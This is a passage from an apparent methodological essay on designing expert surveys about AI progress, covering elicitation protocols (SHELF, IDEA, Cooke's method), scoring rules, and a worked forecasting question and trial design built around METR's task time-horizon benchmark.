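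An earlier cut-off helps only if the organizers can calculate scores and pay people after general AI arrives and before the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would follow within days, Ruth has no reason to include it in her forecast, whatever the cut-off. In practice, the size of the distortion depends on how much forecasters care about the score. Someone who answers a survey for a flat fee, or who wants to warn people, loses nothing by reporting 50%.

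## Designs for better questions about AI progress

No form can pay Ruth for a forecast about a world in which nobody is left to score it. Organizers can reduce most of the other distortions by changing the question, the form or the analysis, though few of these remedies have been tested directly on AI experts.

| Design | Distortion it reduces | Main cost | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least five quantiles, including 5% and 95% | Tails that the analyst has to invent | A longer form | Partly; people name ranges that are too narrow |
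| Drawing the implied curve and letting the expert correct it | Curves that miss the expert's own answers | Software and time | Not on AI experts |
| Several peaks | A forced curve family | Careless bumps | In copying tasks; otherwise calculation |
| A logged warning instead of a width limit | Missing tails and shifted medians | Some slips survive | Calculation only |
| A range far beyond the trend, with "not by then" | Probability lost past the end of the range | Extreme values may influence answers | Proofs about scoring; effect on answers unknown |
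| A logarithmic axis for quantities that grow by multiples | Too little room for detail at low values | Unfamiliar to some experts | Calculation only |
| Random assignment to two formats, with both results published | Wording effects hidden inside one number | Half the sample per format | Yes, in the surveys of AI researchers |
| Both formats for some experts, who see any conflict | Contradictory answers | More time; answers no longer independent | Not in those surveys |
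| A score that fits the decision at stake | Weak incentives where readers need accuracy most | Harder comparisons between questions | Proofs and calculation |
| Published raw answers | Analysts' choices that nobody can check | Less privacy on small panels | Yes, by reanalysis of the 2023 survey |

A form that stops at the 75% quantile, as LEAP's does, leaves analysts to guess how the top quarter of the probability is spread. Also asking for the 95% quantile would leave only a twentieth to guess. But people tend to name ranges that are too narrow, so a safer form asks for the probability of exceeding each of several values, and uses different values for different experts. It then calculates the quantiles and shows the expert both the probabilities and the quantiles.

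Respondents to the researcher survey typed numbers into text fields and, as Adamczewski points out, never saw the curves that analysts later fitted to their answers. Those whose 90% answers became near certainty in the fitted curves would probably have objected if they had seen them. If a survey shows respondents their forecasts on a graph, the graph should start empty, since many people leave a ready-made curve as it is.

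When an expert enters a very wide probability curve, a form without a width limit could show the message, "You are giving a 20% chance to values above 3,000. Is that right?" It should show similar messages for very narrow curves, or the warnings will push everyone toward confidence. If the form also records each warning and the expert's response, analysts can see how often a wide curve was a mistake.

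When experts answer a question in two formats, the survey should save their first answers before showing them any conflict, because some people will resolve the conflict by copying one answer into the other. Researchers can then use the first answers to measure the effect of the format, and the revised ones to see which answer people prefer after thinking about both.

An organizer who can make only a few of these changes should start by asking the tail questions and keeping the raw answers. Both take little effort, and later analysts can redo almost everything else, but they cannot recover tail forecasts that the survey never asked for.

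### Three established protocols

Statisticians and risk analysts have developed whole procedures for collecting expert judgments. *SHELF*, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, brings a small group together with a facilitator:

1. The facilitator circulates a summary of the evidence and trains the experts in giving probabilities.
2. Each expert privately writes down the limits of the plausible range, then a median and quartiles.
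3. The facilitator fits a curve to each person's answers and shows the curves to the group.
4. The experts discuss why they differ.
5. They agree on one distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion.
6. The facilitator shows them what it implies, and they adjust it.

SHELF therefore includes the correction step that the researcher survey lacked. Mikkola and colleagues list it among the few elicitation tools that still have active developers, but they say the practical value of such methods is extremely difficult and costly to evaluate. SHELF's final agreement is a drawback for AI forecasts. If half the group expects a breakthrough and half doesn't, readers need to see that split, and a facilitator who fits a single-peaked curve could hide it.

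In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), experts first research a question and answer it alone, giving their lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess. They then see one another's answers and discuss the evidence. Each makes a second, private estimate, and the organizer averages these without asking for consensus. In 2018, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues tested the protocol by having 76 people in eight groups forecast 14 quantities concerning the Great Barrier Reef (*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*). Group averages almost always did better than individuals, and the discussion round improved the estimates further.

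The analysis after an IDEA exercise can still distort the answers. Lamothe (2026), in *Implementing a Three-step Expert-elicitation Approach to Inform Ecological Decision-making*, describes a version for Canada's fisheries department in which experts estimate the probability of an event. The software turns each expert's three numbers L, M and U (lowest, best guess and highest) into a *PERT curve*, a single hump between L and U with its peak at M. On a scale running from 0 at L to 1 at U, it is a beta distribution with parameters

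1 + λ(M − L)/(U − L) and 1 + λ(U − M)/(U − L),

where λ sets how tightly the curve gathers around the best guess. Lamothe uses a λ of 5. Suppose an organizer applied the same curve to Ruth's benchmark forecast, and she gave 10, 25 and 90. The curve would put about 3% of its probability above 60, where she puts 25%. It would also treat a score above 90 as impossible. The averaging step keeps disagreement between experts, but by then the curve has removed most of the disagreement within Ruth's own forecast.

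*Cooke's classical method* weights experts by their performance. They give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the questions of interest and for about ten or more *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. A well-calibrated expert should see 5% of the answers fall below her lowest quantile, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above her highest. If she has N seed questions and the actual shares are s₁ to s₄, the analyst calculates

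2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where the pᵢ are the expected shares. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. The analyst multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower distributions, and uses the product as the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights across 33 professional studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). They used some seed questions to set the performance weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights did better in 26 of the studies on a measure that combines calibration and information, because they produced narrower distributions. Equal weights were better calibrated, so performance weights may be a poor choice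 for anyone concerned mainly with outcomes that fall outside the forecast range.

Seed questions are hard to find for AI. Experts already know the results of past benchmarks, and future results depend on the same few models. Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. For the first, one answer falls below her range, four in the lower part of it, four in the upper part and one above it. For the second, the counts are zero, two, four and four. Their calibration scores are 0.83 and 0.006, so her weight is almost 140 times his if their information scores are equal. That would be reasonable if his four misses were unrelated, but if one new training method made all four benchmarks jump, the formula counts a single mistake four times.

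Procedures with several rounds also take a lot of participants' time. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues used two rounds to set priorities for research on AI forecasting, 15 of the 32 experts they invited took part, and 12 finished. Discussion may be less useful where the best-informed people work for competing companies and can't share what they know. Of the three protocols, IDEA seems the easiest to adapt, because it works remotely and doesn't require agreement or seed questions. An organizer should replace its three numbers with a fuller set of answers.

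### A worked question about task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the *50% time horizon*. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff estimate how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying skilled professionals to attempt it. They run an AI agent on each task six times, then fit an S-shaped curve relating its success rate to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the agent can manage, and the agent itself may finish them much faster.

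The 2025 paper estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On November 20, 2026, it published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week means 40 hours, the horizon would reach about 520 hours by the end of 2027 at that pace.

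LEAP asked about METR's benchmark between April 20 and May 11, 2026, but used the 80% horizon, which is shorter because it requires more reliable success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

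LEAP also asked when AI would achieve 80% success on tasks of 8 hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The experts' forecasts imply very different growth rates. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December requires task length to double about every seven months, but going from 3.4 to 8 hours by the end of 2030 implies a doubling time of more than three years. Some experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, or read "8 hours or more" as including much longer tasks. Showing each expert both answers and the growth they implied would have revealed whether they intended the difference.

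For a forecast of the 50% horizon at the end of 2027, the wording could be:

> What is the longest 50% time horizon, in hours, that METR will have published by March 31, 2028, for an AI model released to the public by December 31, 2027? The answer is METR's central estimate from the newest task suite it applied to that model. If METR says only that the longest horizon exceeds 200 hours, the answer is "above 200 hours." If METR publishes no horizon for any model released during 2027, the organizers will annul the question.

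The three extra months allow for delays, since METR needs at least one or two weeks for an evaluation and sometimes publishes much later. METR also doesn't promise to test every important model, so experts have to forecast its choices as well as AI progress. A separate question should ask for the probability of annulment, because the main forecast is conditional on the question not being annulled.

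The clause about 200 hours may be needed. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post about METR's benchmark, suggests that METR may not be able to tell next year whether a horizon exceeds that length. Under the log score, the clause gives Ruth no reason to misstate her total chance of a result above 200 hours. It can affect how she spreads that chance, because the spread changes her score only if METR gives an exact figure. If she thinks METR could measure 300 hours but not 3,000, she maximizes her expected score by reporting more probability near 300 than she believes.

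If a question resolves on METR's published time horizon, disputes about measurement don't affect the score, but those disputes are large. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for error in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, and counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Organizers could therefore also ask how many times longer the record horizon will be than today's when METR measures both on the same tasks.

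The axis should be logarithmic and run from 10 to 100,000 hours, with both ends open. The lower end leaves room for METR to revise its figures downward if it finds another error like the one it corrected in March 2026. The upper end is about 50 years of full-time work, which AI could reach by the end of 2027 only if the horizon doubled about three times as fast as it does now. The range is this wide because experts can underestimate progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher says their January 14 forecasts for 2026 already seemed much too conservative a month later.

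Equal distances on this axis don't represent equal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) replaced METR's curve with a more flexible one for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The relationship was close to a straight line elsewhere, but nobody knows whether that continues at 10,000 hours.

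A random half of the experts would give the chance that the horizon exceeds each of seven lengths. The rest would name their 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 95% quantiles. Each expert would then see the curve implied by their answers and correct it, and a small group would then answer in the other format. A companion question could ask when METR will first publish a horizon of at least 2,000 hours, about a work year. Its dates would run to the end of 2036, with "not by then" as the last option. Experts who chose that option could also say how likely "never" is, but that answer would not be scored.

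Suppose Ruth gives these answers:

| Length | Ruth's chance of a longer horizon |
|---|---|
| 30 hours | 98% |
| 100 hours | 85% |
| 300 hours | 55% |
| 1,000 hours | 30% |
| 3,000 hours | 20% |
| 10,000 hours | 7% |
| 100,000 hours | 1% |

If the form spreads the probability evenly along the logarithmic axis between these lengths, her median is about 380 hours, and her 5% and 95% quantiles are 40 and 22,000 hours. She gives more probability to lengths between 3,000 and 10,000 hours than to those between 1,000 and 3,000 because she thinks a new training method may bring a jump.

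The table below scores her answer and a normal curve with the same axis and median. A width limit sets the curve's standard deviation at a factor of two, which leaves only a 0.15% chance of more than 3,000 hours. The log score uses the density per tenfold increase in length, and CRPS counts a tenfold increase as one unit.

| Result and report | Log score (higher is better) | CRPS (lower is better) |
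|---|---|---|
| 500 hours, Ruth's full answer | −0.74 | 0.19 |
| 500 hours, curve with width limit | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 5,000 hours, Ruth's full answer | −1.39 | 0.65 |
| 5,000 hours, curve with width limit | −6.61 | 0.95 |

The narrow curve scores better under both rules if progress roughly follows the trend, and worse under both if there is a jump. Its loss from a jump is about five and a half times its gain from on-trend progress under the log score, and about three times under CRPS. Organizers whose readers mainly want warning of a jump should therefore use the log score here, and could publish CRPS beside it.

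### A trial of the width limit

The case against width limits rests mostly on calculations about ideal forecasters and on one contestant's account of the Hypermind form. A randomized trial could show how AI experts respond to a limit. It could put the METR question to two groups and pay everyone a flat fee, so that no prize affects the answers.

Both groups would enter a single bell-shaped curve on the logarithmic axis, using sliders for its center and width. The form would cap the standard deviation at a factor of two for one group, and for the other it would accept any width but show a warning above a factor of two. A single curve misrepresents some beliefs, but because both groups would use one, they would differ only in how the form treats wide curves. After submitting the curve, every expert would also answer a question in plain words about how likely the horizon is to exceed 3,000 hours.

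The main outcome would be the probability that each expert's curve puts above 3,000 hours. A curve matched to the mean and spread of Ruth's belief would put about 18% there without the limit, but less than 1% with the limit and the same center. The final question would help explain any difference between the groups. If their curves differed but their plain answers were similar, the limit changed only what the experts could enter. If the limited group also gave lower plain answers, the form had probably affected what they thought. Organizers should also record how many experts reached the limit, and how many in the other group narrowed their curves after the warning.

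The trial would measure distortion, which doesn't depend on the result, so the organizers could report their findings before 2028. It wouldn't show which group was more accurate, because one result is too little evidence to compare two sets of forecasts.

The sample size depends on how much experts disagree. For a standard comparison with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

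16 × (standard deviation of the answers / difference to detect)²

people. In the 2023 researcher survey, answers about the chance of HLMI within 10 years ran from 0% at the 15th percentile to 50% at the 85th. This suggests a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. If answers about METR's benchmark vary as much, detecting an average difference of 10 points would take about 90 experts per group, or 180 in total. Detecting 5 points would take four times as many. Because many answers will be close to zero, the organizers should check the result by reshuffling the group labels many times and seeing how often chance alone produces as large a gap.

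Getting 180 complete answers would take about 480 invitations at the participation rates of Gruetzemacher and colleagues. Starting with LEAP's panel of 339 experts would be easier. It could also reduce the number of experts needed, because analysts could use members' earlier forecasts to adjust for how optimistic each person already was about AI progress. If those forecasts correlated at 0.7 with the new answers, about 45 experts per group would be enough to detect a difference of 10 points.
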